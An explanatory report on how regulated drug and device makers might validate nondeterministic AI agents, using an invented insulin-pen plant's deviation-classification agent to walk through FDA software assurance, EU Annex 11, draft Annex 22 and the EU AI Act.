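# Validating nondeterministic AI agents under regulated software validation rules

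## What software validation requires and how AI agents differ

Software validation means producing documented evidence that a program is fit for its intended use, which covers the task, users, inputs and conditions a company has stated for it. US and EU rules require makers of medicines and medical devices to validate both software inside a device and software that helps run a factory. These companies built their validation methods around programs that follow explicit instructions and return the same result each time. Vendors now offer them AI agents, systems in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses its own steps, calls tools such as a database search, and takes actions towards a goal. Many agents are nondeterministic, meaning they can give different outputs for identical inputs. Whether such an agent can be validated, and with what evidence, depends first on what validation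 requires of an ordinary program.

### A spreadsheet that monitors a curing process

*Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use software to make medical devices or run their quality systems. In one of its examples, a manufacturer cures a part by holding it at a set temperature for a set time so that a material hardens. Staff type the time and temperature readings into a commercial spreadsheet. The FDA considers that assessing the vendor and installing the spreadsheet properly may be enough for that use alone. Then somebody adds a custom formula that calculates statistics from the readings, and the plant starts using those statistics to judge the curing process. The software is the same, but its intended use has changed, and the manufacturer may now have to validate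 the formula.

Suppose the written specification requires the formula to average the readings from one cure and show a warning if the average falls below 120 degrees. A tester enters readings that average 119, works out by hand what should appear, and compares that with the formula's output. This is verification, checking that software meets its written specification. Now suppose the oven drops to 90 degrees for ten minutes and runs hot for the rest of the cure. The average stays above 120, no warning appears, and the part comes out soft. The formula met its specification, but the specification was wrong for the job. Only validation, which compares the software with the job, would catch that. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) makes the same distinction. It defines validation as objective evidence that the specifications match users' needs and intended uses, and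 that the software can fulfil its requirements "consistently".

Testers also need an acceptance criterion, a performance level that the company sets before testing and that the software must reach. For the formula, it might be a warning in each of thirty trial cures with a known fault. The FDA treats the expected result, written down in advance, as an essential part of any test case. It also acknowledges that nobody can test forever, that most software is too complex to test exhaustively, and that a test that finds no errors may only have been superficial. Validation therefore ends in a "level of confidence", and the effort put into it should grow with the harm that a failure could do.

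Once the formula passes, it is in a validated state, which means the evidence from validation still applies to the software now running. Months later, an engineer might insert a row that makes the average omit the last reading without warning. Companies use change control to prevent this. Before anyone alters the software, someone must record the proposed change and assess what it could affect. The company then runs the tests that the assessment calls for before putting the software back into use. The FDA held in 2002 that after any change, however small, the company must re-establish the software's validation status. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 to software failures, and 192 of those involved defects introduced by changes made after the first release. These figures are old, but they explain why the rules rely so heavily on change control.

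Certification is a separate decision, made by an outside authority, that a company may sell or use a product for a stated purpose. The term includes what the FDA calls clearance and approval. No authority certifies the curing spreadsheet. The manufacturer validates it, keeps the records, and answers for them during inspections.

### Where the rules came from

The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) dates US good manufacturing practice requirements for devices to 1978. The version that took effect in June 1997 added design controls and required companies to validate both device software and the software they use in production. In March 1997 the FDA had also published a rule on electronic records, which is Part 11 of Title 21 in the federal code (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). Under the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, companies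 that keep such records electronically must validate their systems to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" and the ability to spot invalid or altered records. The 2002 guidance then set out how a manufacturer might validate software, starting from written requirements and continuing through design, coding, testing and maintenance, with each test traceable to a requirement.

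Europe's counterpart for medicines is an annex to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, which govern the quality of medicine production. The current version, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), came into operation on 30 June 2011. Manufacturers must trace user requirements throughout a system's life, change the system only by a defined procedure, and evaluate it periodically to confirm that it remains "in a valid state". *Annex 11* also sets out a principle that matters a good deal for AI. When a system replaces a manual operation, product quality must be no lower, and the overall risk of the process no higher, than when people did the work.

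Software inside a device has its own international standard, IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard sets out life-cycle processes for developing and maintaining the software but does not cover validation or final release (IEC, 2006), so a company that follows every process in it still has validation to do. The committee in charge has been trying for years to revise the first edition, and Johner (2026), in *IEC 62304 2nd Edition*, reports growing doubts about whether that edition still reflects the state of the art.

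The most recent large change came on 2 February 2026, when the US device rules incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management at device makers. A US manufacturer's duty to validate production and quality software now rests on clauses of that standard, which make the effort proportionate to risk. One day later, the FDA issued the current text of its computer software assurance guidance. It replaced only the part of the 2002 document that covers production and quality-system software, and it lists artificial intelligence among the tools to which companies can apply its approach. In Europe, a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence were still in progress in late November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*. The published draft of Annex 22 would exclude probabilistic models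 from the most critical uses.

None of the rules in force requires identical outputs. They use the terms "consistently", "consistent intended performance" and "valid state". Testers came to rely on repeatable output because ordinary programs produced it.

### Three assumptions under strain

From here on, this report uses the invented example of a plant that makes prefilled insulin pens for the US and the EU. When something goes wrong on the line (a filling pump drifts, a label roll runs out halfway through a batch), staff write a deviation report, the standard record of a departure from approved procedure. The plant is considering a "deviation agent" that would read each report, look up similar past records, propose a severity class, and open corrective tasks for the engineers.

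The established methods assume that someone can specify the software's behaviour. The FDA stated in its 2002 guidance that software cannot be validated without predetermined, documented requirements. These typically list every input, output and function, and the ranges of values that the program will accept. For the curing formula, such a list fits on half a page. The deviation agent takes in free text from whoever was on shift. The plant can list the severity classes, but not the reports the agent might receive or the lines of enquiry it might follow. The same guidance describes a complete design specification as one that relieves the programmer of ad hoc design decisions, but an agent's model makes such decisions while it runs.

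An AI tool is easier to validate when its task is narrower. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), a trade-press opinion piece, compares two descriptions of a tool for deviations. In the first, the tool retrieves and summarises related closed deviations for a human investigator. In the second, it determines the probable root cause. The model and the records could be the same in both, but the second task needs far more evidence, and success at the first is little evidence of success at the second. Even the narrower task has no complete list of correct outputs, because two good summaries of the same record may have no sentences in common.

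Validation also assumes that results are reproducible. Regression testing, the usual check after a change, means rerunning cases that the program has already passed and comparing the new results with the old. If the curing formula gives 121.6 today on the same readings that gave 121.4 last month, something has broken, but a change in how the deviation agent words its rationale may not mean that anything has. Comparing the agent's old and new results is therefore not a reliable way to detect faults unless someone first decides which differences count.

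Finally, the methods assume that software stays the same after it is tested. Software does not wear out, as the FDA observed in 2002, and thousands of copies work exactly like the original. A company that controls changes therefore knows that it is still running the program it tested. It may not know this about an agent that relies on a third party's model and on records that change daily.

### Where the variation comes from

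Randomness in AI has at least five causes, and they weaken validation evidence in different ways.

Sampling is the best-known source of nondeterminism. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

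In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

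The cause is the way busy servers do arithmetic. Computers round the numbers inside a model, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch depends on traffic, and the low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When He's team at Thinking Machines substituted routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors, whose cores finish their work in no fixed order, but the team repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time, so this could not be the whole explanation. A plant that rents a model from a vendor can't see or control the other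 customers' traffic, so the variation looks random to the plant.

The experiment covered only one prompt and one model, and the 80 distinct texts did not all give different answers. Queens is in New York City, for example, so a text that names the borough can agree with one that names the city. A deviation agent that gave 80 differently worded rationales but the same severity class each time might be acceptable. Varied wording is a greater concern for an agent than for a chatbot, though, because an agent's text also controls its tools. A slightly different search phrase can retrieve different past records, which may support a different severity class.

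Tool results and context also vary, independently of the model. The deviation agent searches an archive that grows every day, so it will find different precedents for the same report in June than in March. A fully deterministic system would do the same, because the archive is part of its input. A tester who holds only the report constant will therefore still see the output change.

Some models, called adaptive models, also learn from new cases during use by adjusting their parameters, the internal numbers that determine their behaviour. A static model's parameters are frozen, but a product that uses one can still change, because many products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that an outside vendor often hosts. Drapeau points out that the vendor can replace the parameters, the standing instructions or the safety filters on its own schedule, which turns an engineering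 matter into a compliance problem.

A tester can measure the effects of sampling and batching by running the same case many times, and can eliminate variation from the archive by testing against a fixed copy. But repeating tests today cannot show how the model will behave after further learning or a vendor update.

A static model can be nondeterministic. The model in the Feynman experiment gave varying outputs even though its parameters were frozen for all 1,000 runs. A deterministic tool can also be unpredictable. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool similar to the deviation agent. A European drug company had built it to read incident descriptions and propose a risk class. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging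 site. When descriptions lacked words it knew, such as "sterile", it rated the events low or medium, though some should have been high. The quality team approved each classification, and the pattern emerged only when someone compared results by site over several months. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the failure it describes doesn't require randomness, because a fully deterministic tool could have under-rated the same events every time.

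The curing formula can also go wrong on an input that nobody tested, such as a zero from a dead sensor, but an engineer can read the formula and work out beforehand what a zero will do. With a model that has billions of parameters, the engineer in practice has to run it on an unfamiliar report to find out what it does.

### Variable things that industry already validates

Drug makers routinely validate things that vary, which is a good reason not to rule out an agent for variation alone. Drapeau makes this argument using cell-based potency assays, which measure how strongly a drug acts by exposing living cells to it. Living cells do not respond identically from one day to the next, so laboratories define the assay's performance characteristics, set acceptance criteria, check that the test system is suitable, monitor the results, and let only qualified people run it.

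Aseptic manufacture, the filling of sterile products without contaminating them, is a better parallel for an agent, because people are one source of the variation. A plant tests the process by running a simulation with a nutrient medium in place of the drug. Operators carry out every intervention that real production would require, under representative conditions, and the plant then checks for microbial growth. The result applies to the room, equipment and people together. Drapeau, who reports having run these simulations for a fair part of a career, recalls one that failed because of an operator's technique, although the room was not at fault. Drapeau therefore proposes testing the workflow, meaning a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, against criteria set beforehand, instead of asking whether a language model is valid in isolation.

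On this view, nondeterministic software could always be in a validated state, as long as the company could characterise the variation, bound it, and detect any change in it. The wording of the rules supports that reading, and so does a passage in the 2002 guidance that isn't about AI. In it, the FDA recommends statistical testing as an advanced method, in which testers draw large numbers of random cases from a profile of expected, hazardous or malicious use. That is close to what an agent would need, but the FDA recommends it on the one condition that the software product is stable.

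The argument shows that variation alone does not rule out validating an agent. If the agent words its answers differently, or even splits 95 to 5 between two severity classes on a borderline report, the plant can measure the split and decide whether it is tolerable. Two experienced quality engineers might well disagree too, and few plants have ever measured how often. The argument is much weaker as a positive case for agents. An assay measures one quantity in a known kind of sample, and the laboratory knows roughly why the readings vary. Running the agent a hundred times on one report shows how much it varies on that report, but gives no comparable assurance about the next report, which may describe something no one at the plant has seen before.

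### What is harder with language models

Drapeau concedes much of this, and locates the difficulty in a combination of properties that assays and operators do not share.

A fair test uses cases the model has not already seen. Otherwise, it may measure recall rather than competence. A company that trains its own classifier can keep its test cases out of the training data. But a company that rents a foundation model cannot inspect the vendor's training data, so it cannot show that its test cases, or documents much like them, were absent. The insulin plant's private archive is a safer source of test cases than published material, but deviation reports across the industry are similar enough that some doubt remains.

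AI agents also lack a trustworthy signal of doubt. A conventional classifier can report a confidence score, and if the score is well calibrated, the company can send low-scoring cases to a person. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but these measure how likely the wording is in its context, not whether the statement is true. The model can assign high probability to a false statement that a past deviation had the same cause. Asking the model to explain its answer may not solve this, because the same process generates the explanation, which may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

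People can also be confidently wrong, and GMP manages this risk through training, procedures and a named person who is accountable for each decision. But ten engineers who classify deviations will make somewhat different mistakes, which gives colleagues a chance of noticing them. If a single model classifies every deviation, it can repeat the same mistake for every user for months, as the packaging site found.

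Bounded variation depends on stability, which vendor changes undo. A laboratory knows when it switches to a new cell line, but a manufacturer may have no sign that its vendor has altered a hosted model and that its validation evidence no longer applies. If nobody at the plant can observe the change, change control cannot act on it.

The FDA regarded testing every path through even ordinary software as generally unachievable, but people can at least read those paths in the code. An agent can take different paths through the same task on two runs. Suppose it needs twenty steps to handle a deviation, and at each step there is a 1% chance that it departs from what it did in the test. If the steps are independent, it repeats the tested path in 0.99²⁰ of runs, or about 82%, and departs from it in the other 18%. Many of those departures will be harmless, but a few may end in a corrective task that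 no engineer would have opened. Because the agent searches the archive where that task is stored, the task can become a precedent for the next report.

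## Deciding which rules apply and whether an agent is allowed

The deviation agent at the insulin-pen plant would run on a large language model hosted by an outside vendor and start whenever someone submits a deviation report. Suppose a night-shift operator reports that the dose buttons felt stiff on 14 pens at the functional test, and that the crew stopped the line, checked the lubricant and restarted. The agent turns the report into search terms, searches the archive of closed deviations, and finds two similar cases, one of which engineers had traced to a bad batch of lubricant. It then writes a summary, proposes a severity class (low, medium or high) with a short rationale, and opens a task in the plant's quality system for an engineer to test the current lubricant.

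A deviation's class determines how much work follows. At this plant, staff can close a low deviation with a short note, but for a high one they hold the batch until they finish a full investigation. The agent does not learn from the cases it handles, so its parameters stay the same until the vendor releases a new version. The plant has not yet decided how much of this work the agent should do alone, a decision that matters at least as much under the rules as the choice of model.

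### One model under three sets of rules

Regulators of medicines and devices mostly classify software by what a company uses it for. For example, the insulin company might use the same hosted model in three projects.

The deviation agent helps run a factory's quality system, so, like the curing spreadsheet, it needs validation but no outside approval.

The second project is a phone app that reads a patient's glucose measurements and recommends an insulin dose. Because its purpose is treatment, it is a medical device even though it has no hardware of its own. Regulators call this "software as a medical device". The company still has to validate the app, but an outside authority must also certify it. In the US that is the FDA, and in the EU it is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess devices. A wrong dose from the app goes straight to a patient, without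 the further factory checks that could catch a wrong severity class.

In the third project, the model reads doctors' notes from a clinical trial and counts episodes of low blood sugar, and the company includes the counts in an application for a new insulin. Regulators then have to decide whether to believe the counts. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers this case, and Drapeau stresses how much it differs from conventional validation. The company follows seven steps to assess the model's credibility for one defined context of use, not for the system in general. It first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's role in answering it. It then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. In the remaining steps, the company plans the tests, carries them out, records them, and judges whether the result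 is good enough for that context. The draft guidance does not cover uses for internal efficiency, such as drafting the text of a submission.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) are trying to bring their approaches to this third kind of use closer together. They jointly published guiding principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. EMA (2026) also describes work on a shared glossary, which has to allow for different legal definitions in the US and the EU.

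Software can move between these regimes without any change to its code. Suppose the company asks a regulator to accept a wider tolerance on fill volume, and supports the request with the deviation agent's counts of low-severity filling problems over two years. The agent's counts are now evidence for a regulatory decision. The validation file that satisfied an inspector at the plant may not address whether the counts are reliable enough for that, because nobody there had meant to use them that way. A company therefore needs to write down the intended use before it decides which rules apply, and to revisit that decision whenever somebody finds a new use for the output.

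### A pen that is both a drug and a device

Even the factory tool falls under more than one set of rules. US law treats a prefilled insulin pen as a combination product because it joins a drug and a device. (Insulin has legally counted as a biological product since March 2020, which adds some requirements.) Part 4 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies both the drug and the device manufacturing rules to such a product.

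The plant can either show that it meets both the drug rules and the device rules in full, or take a streamlined route, in which it meets one set in full and adds listed provisions from the other. A plant that starts from the drug rules adds the device provisions on management responsibility, design controls, purchasing, and corrective and preventive action, plus installation and servicing where the product needs them. The deviation agent's summaries and tasks feed into corrective and preventive action, which is the process of finding the cause of a problem and stopping it from happening again. The agent therefore works in one of the areas where the device rules add to the drug rules.

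The stiff dose button is a fault in the device part of the pen, while a pump that underfills cartridges causes a fault in the drug part. The same agent would read both reports, search the same archive and open both tasks. The plant could build two agents, but it may not be clear from a report at first which part is at fault. A pen that delivers too little insulin, for example, could have a short fill or a bad mechanism. Someone would then have to diagnose the fault before choosing an agent to help diagnose it, so it makes more sense to validate one agent against both sets of duties. The FDA's computer software assurance guidance covers the device side.

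Under the drug rules, the plant must investigate unexplained discrepancies in a batch, and its quality unit, the department with authority to approve or reject product, must make sure the investigation is complete. In April 2026, Drapeau reports, the FDA sent a warning letter to a company that had put AI-generated specifications and master production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit. The letter had a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI, but the FDA relied on an existing rule about the quality unit's responsibilities. A company that failed to review the same documents after an outside consultant wrote them would have broken the same rule.

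In the EU, by contrast, a prefilled pen that patients throw away when empty counts as a medicine, although its device part must meet the relevant safety and performance requirements for devices. The deviation agent therefore falls under EU GMP, including Annex 11 on computerised systems. The plant fills pens for both markets on the same lines, so a deviation on a shared line affects both. If European inspectors do not accept the agent, the plant can hardly keep it for the American pens alone.

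### What draft Annex 22 would exclude

The rules covered so far depend on what the agent is used for. Under Europe's draft Annex 22, the type of model matters too. EMA's working group of GMP inspectors wrote the six-page draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates that extends well beyond Europe. According to Drapeau, the FDA and the UK's medicines regulator were observers. Drapeau also notes that a manufacturer exporting to the EU must meet EU GMP wherever its plant is.

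PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, which supplements Annex 11, covers models that learned their function from data and are used in critical GMP applications. These are applications with "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity", such as deciding whether to accept or reject a product.

The draft covers only models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and whose output is deterministic. Models that fail either condition "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft then applies the same exclusion to generative AI and large language models by name.

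Companies may still use generative models in non-critical work, so the draft annex does not ban language models from medicine factories, although people often describe it as a ban. For these non-critical uses, staff with adequate qualifications and training must always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use, and the company may apply the rest of the annex where it fits. The trade federation IFPMA (2026) also reads the draft as covering static, deterministic models and explicitly excluding dynamic, probabilistic and generative ones.

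The words "Following the above" suggest that the draft excludes language models because their output is probabilistic. But Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers from a language model by changing its arithmetic routines, and a plant that ran its agent the same way could argue that it had met the determinism condition. The draft would still exclude the agent, because it names language models separately. Identical output would also add little safety, since a model can repeat a wrong severity class as reliably as a right one. Any good reason to keep language models out of critical work must therefore be something other than variation between runs.

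### Sorting an agent by its properties

The draft never uses the word "agent", but Drapeau argues that it still covers agents because a company can classify them by the properties the draft defines. An agent built on a large language model is generative, one that adapts during use is dynamic, and one that can take different paths through the same task on two runs is probabilistic. Any one of these properties is enough to exclude an agent from critical applications.

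The deviation agent is clearly generative and probabilistic, but whether it is static is less clear. The draft's glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters are final, so the agent qualifies between vendor releases. But the scope section describes static models as ones that do not adapt their performance "by incorporating new data", and new cases in the agent's archive can change how it rates a report. The ambiguity makes no difference for the deviation agent, which is already excluded because it is generative and because it is probabilistic. It would matter for a conventional classifier that consults a growing database, so the final text should resolve it.

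Splitting the agent into parts may not help. Suppose the language model only extracts facts from the report, and a small deterministic classifier uses them to propose the severity class. The classifier would pass on its own. But under the draft, a model may consist of several models that each automate a step, and this chain can still propose different classes for the same report because the extracted facts can differ. A plant would have a stronger case if an operator entered the facts in a structured form, the classifier worked from that form, and the language model played no part in determining the class.

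The other half of the test is whether the application is critical, which the draft explains only with the phrase about direct impact and a few illustrations. The draft gives little support to the argument a company could make that a tool which only proposes a severity class has no direct impact because an engineer makes the decision. Its clauses on human review of a model's output are among the rules for critical applications, and they would have nothing to apply to if having a reviewer were enough to make an application non-critical.

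### The dispute over the exclusion

The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and received about 1,300 comments. EMA reports that industry associations met regulators on 4 February 2026 and asked for a more flexible approach, which could allow generative AI and language models even in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supported their use. The regulators replied that they were in "listening mode" and had no position on the points raised. They also warned against expecting very detailed rules, because much depends on context and companies carry the final responsibility.

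By April the inspectors had finished reviewing the comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from a conference in Copenhagen that one of the most significant themes in the comments was opposition to banning any technology outright. Many respondents wanted the annex's requirements to depend instead on how critical the use is, what the company intends, and what controls and oversight surround the model.

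Industry's best argument is that determinism is a poor guide to risk. If the tool that under-rated a packaging site's deviations was static and deterministic, the draft would have allowed it in critical use, subject to testing. A careful company might have caught the problem, since the draft's test clauses mention geographical site as one way to divide the test data. By contrast, the draft excludes every language model from critical use, however narrow the task and however easily a person could check the result.

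The inspectors have published less about their reasons, and the draft does not explain the exclusion. The closest thing to an explanation is a list of questions that EMA sent to experts before a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 and published on its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*. One question is about high-risk uses in which deficiencies are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. Severity classification fits that description fairly well. A scale can show that a pump has underfilled a cartridge, but if an agent wrongly rates the stiff dose buttons as low severity, the full investigation that might have exposed the mistake never takes place.

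Several other questions concern guardrails, the checks that a company builds around a model to block or flag bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably these can prevent, detect or contain invented data and incorrect recommendations, and what evidence would justify trusting them. It asked how they stay effective when the underlying model changes, and what happens when a supplier runs them outside the manufacturer's control. It asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and whether the effort could become so disproportionate that a company should not use generative AI there.

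These concerns are about hidden errors, unreliable safeguards and suppliers' control, and they would all apply even to a language model that always gave the same output for the same input. So the inspectors' worries seem sound, but the draft's wording expresses them poorly.

A flat exclusion is easier to enforce than a risk-based rule. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a tool uses a language model. Judging a company's case that its guardrails make the tool safe takes much longer and requires skills that few inspectorates can have in depth. The company also has an interest in the outcome, because it wants to use the tool. Industry's proposal would leave inspectors to decide much of what the annex would otherwise settle. That may be the right approach, but only if inspectors are trained for it.

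In an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said the drafting group's key task is to decide whether the text can move away from classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic. It would instead focus on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a company can reduce the risks.

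The workshop followed a month later. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists lead speakers for six topics, all of them from EFPIA, which represents drug companies in Europe, or from two professional associations, the PDA and ISPE. Validation and life-cycle management had the longest slot, at 75 minutes, and cybersecurity and outsourcing had the shortest, at 25. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but the listed presentations came from the side that had asked for the change. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day.

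Drapeau doubts that regulators would spend two days gathering evidence on guardrails for a technology they had no intention of reconsidering. This is presented as a personal reading of how institutions behave, and it is a fair one. But a regulator that asks whether some decisions cannot be adequately safeguarded may end up with a list of them. A final annex could allow language models in part of critical GMP under conditions while still prohibiting them for the most consequential decisions.

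### When the final text may come

In February 2026, EMA expected the final annex to be published by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, in parallel with the revised Annex 11 and the chapter on documentation. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a 16 June meeting of the group that steers data and AI work across Europe's medicines regulators, give early 2027 as the new expected publication date.

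That date could slip again. If the three texts do move together, they will have to wait for the slowest, and Annex 11 drew more than twice as many comments as Annex 22, around 2,900 according to Paris. In April the drafting group had sorted these comments but not yet reviewed them in detail. The regulators who met in June also wanted a separate discussion to align Annex 22 with forthcoming general guidance on machine learning.

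EMA has said it expects the workshop to produce a report, but neither that report nor a final annex appears to be public as of early December.

The exclusion is only a proposal until a final text takes effect. Until then, the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies, and it does not forbid any kind of model. An inspector can still ask the pen plant how it validated the agent and whether the process carries no more risk than it did when people did the work. The greater danger for the plant is that it could spend a year validating an agent for a critical use, only for the final annex to prohibit that use just as it finishes.

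### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies alongside the GMP rules and also sorts systems largely by use. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. In 2026, lawmakers postponed those requirements through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that was in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces both dates to the new Article 113 of the Act, and the law firm Cooley lists medical devices among the products that the later date covers.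 The insulin company's dosing app would therefore probably face the high-risk duties from August 2028, in addition to device certification. A European Parliament summary adds that the amendments narrow the definition of a "safety component", one of the terms used to decide which built-in systems count as high-risk.

As described, the deviation agent falls outside both high-risk groups, because classifying factory deviations is not on the list of stand-alone high-risk uses and the agent is not part of the pen. That would change if a manager asked the agent, which has read every report on the line, to rank operators by the number of deviations they cause. The Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so that request alone would move the agent into the employment category.

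Regulators are still working out what the amendments mean for medicines. At the June meeting, they asked European Commission colleagues to summarize any implications once the final text was adopted.

### Three versions of the deviation agent

The plant could deploy the agent in three ways. All three would use the same model and archive, none would need certification, and none would be high-risk under the AI Act unless the plant also used the agent to assess staff.

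In the most modest version, the agent finds related past deviations and drafts a summary for the engineer who investigates. The engineer reads the original records, decides the severity and opens any tasks. This version is the best candidate for non-critical use under draft Annex 22, and the engineer is responsible for whether the summary is fit to use. But if the plant files the summary as the official account of the event, an omission could directly affect data integrity, and the use starts to look critical. The engineer can check the summary against the records the agent found, but cannot easily notice a relevant record it missed, so the plant would do well to keep its ordinary search procedure and use the agent's list as an addition. In the US, the plant may use this version after validating it for that purpose.

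If the agent proposes the severity class and an engineer approves it, whether this is allowed depends on the market. Under the draft European annex, this is very probably a critical application, because the class determines whether the plant holds a batch and how deeply it investigates. A language model should therefore not be used for it, even with the engineer's approval. The US rules contain no such exclusion, but the plant must show that the agent and the engineer together do the job properly, which takes considerably more evidence than using the agent for summaries. Because both markets share the filling lines, the European rule would in practice apply to the whole plant. This use would also benefit most from a change in the final annex, because a risk-based rule could allow it under conditions that the current draft does not offer.

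An agent that classifies a deviation, opens the tasks and closes the case alone would fail the draft's test on any reading. It would also be a problem in the US, where the quality unit has to make sure that investigations are complete, because the unit could review a case only after the agent had closed it. Software validation cannot fix that, because the rule is about who is responsible. The plant might propose to let the agent close only low-severity cases, but if the agent also decides which cases are low, nobody will look at the serious ones it misclassifies. The proposal becomes easier to defend if an engineer sets the class and confirms that the investigation is complete before the agent files the paperwork.

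## Setting the amount of evidence by risk

US rules allow the insulin plant to use the deviation agent for summaries, and also for proposing a severity class, if the plant validates it for each use. The rules do not specify how much testing each use needs. For software that helps make medical devices or run their quality system, the FDA recommends deciding this with a method called computer software assurance (CSA). The FDA finalised its CSA guidance in September 2025 and adapted it to the new device rules in February 2026. The guidance is not binding, so a company may use another method, but it must still validate the software. Under CSA, validation should take no more effort than the risk justifies, so a company can do little testing of functions that could hardly hurt anyone and spend the time on riskier ones.

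### From intended use to a risk rating

A company begins by splitting the software into functions and writing down what each one is for. Some functions are used directly in production or the quality system, for example to automate an inspection or maintain a quality record. Others only support that work, for example by testing other software. Both kinds need validation, though supporting functions usually need less. Email and accounting programs need none under these rules. Because one product can contain functions of every kind, the company rates each function separately.

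For each function, the company then identifies how it could foreseeably fail. Foreseeable failures include unlikely ones. The FDA's example is a power cut, which is improbable on any given day but should be expected at some point in a system's life. If a foreseeable failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the function has a high process risk. Otherwise, the risk is not high. The FDA accepts that risk is a spectrum, and companies may use labels such as "intermediate", but the guidance treats everything below high in much the same way.

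Two restocking examples show how the rating works. In both, a planning system orders materials and delivers them to the production line. At one manufacturer, a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them and should reject any that are wrong, so the manufacturer rates the function as an intermediate risk. At the other, the software also checks the materials, and no qualified person does so before they are used. A mix-up there could end up inside a device, so the manufacturer rates the function as a high process risk.

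The ordering and delivery are the same in both cases. The ratings differ because a person at the first manufacturer later checks the materials by hand, so a rating can change even when the software does not. If that manufacturer stopped the manual checks, its restocking function would immediately become high risk. A change-control procedure that reacts only to new software versions would miss this. The company therefore needs to record which checks each rating relies on, and to reassess the rating when somebody proposes to remove one.

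When the process risk is rated high, the company should scale its evidence to the harm that a patient or user could suffer. When the rating is lower, it should scale the evidence to the possible damage to production or the quality system.

### Scripted and unscripted tests

In scripted testing, someone writes the test cases before a person or an automated tool runs them. In the most rigorous form, the test plan lists each step and expected result, a second person may review the plan, and the tester records the result of every case. A lighter form scripts only some cases and leaves the rest to unscripted testing.

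In unscripted testing, the tester does not follow written instructions. The FDA describes several kinds. In scenario testing, the tester works through realistic sequences of interactions with users and other systems. In error guessing, the tester uses knowledge of past failures to guess where the software will break. In exploratory testing, the tester has broad objectives with pass or fail criteria, but designs each test based on the results of earlier ones.

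A scripted test of the deviation agent might submit the report of 14 stiff dose buttons, with a fixed copy of the archive, and require the agent to find the two known precedents and propose the class that engineers had agreed on. An exploratory tester might notice that the agent seems to treat a deviation as less serious whenever the report ends with the crew restarting the line. The tester could then write reports in which the crew restarted after something serious, and see whether the proposed class drops. A script written in advance would be unlikely to include this test, because the idea for it came from watching the agent.

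For functions with high process risk, the FDA suggests scripted testing or a mix of scripted and unscripted testing. For other functions, it suggests unscripted testing. Companies do not have to follow these suggestions, and the FDA says unscripted testing may suit even some high-risk functions better. This matters for agents because a script can cover only the situations its author thought of. But one good unscripted session is weak evidence about software that may behave differently the next time it runs, so the plant should turn whatever the tester discovers into scripted cases that it can run repeatedly.

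Testing is only one of the assurance activities, and low-risk uses such as the basic curing spreadsheet may not need it. The company can assess a vendor by auditing it, reviewing its certificates, or examining how it develops and tests its software. The FDA acknowledges that an audit is not always feasible, and few pen plants could expect to audit the developer of a large language model. Such a vendor's certificates mostly cover security and general software practice. They help the plant judge whether its records are safe with the vendor, but they are almost no help in judging whether the model can rate a deviation.

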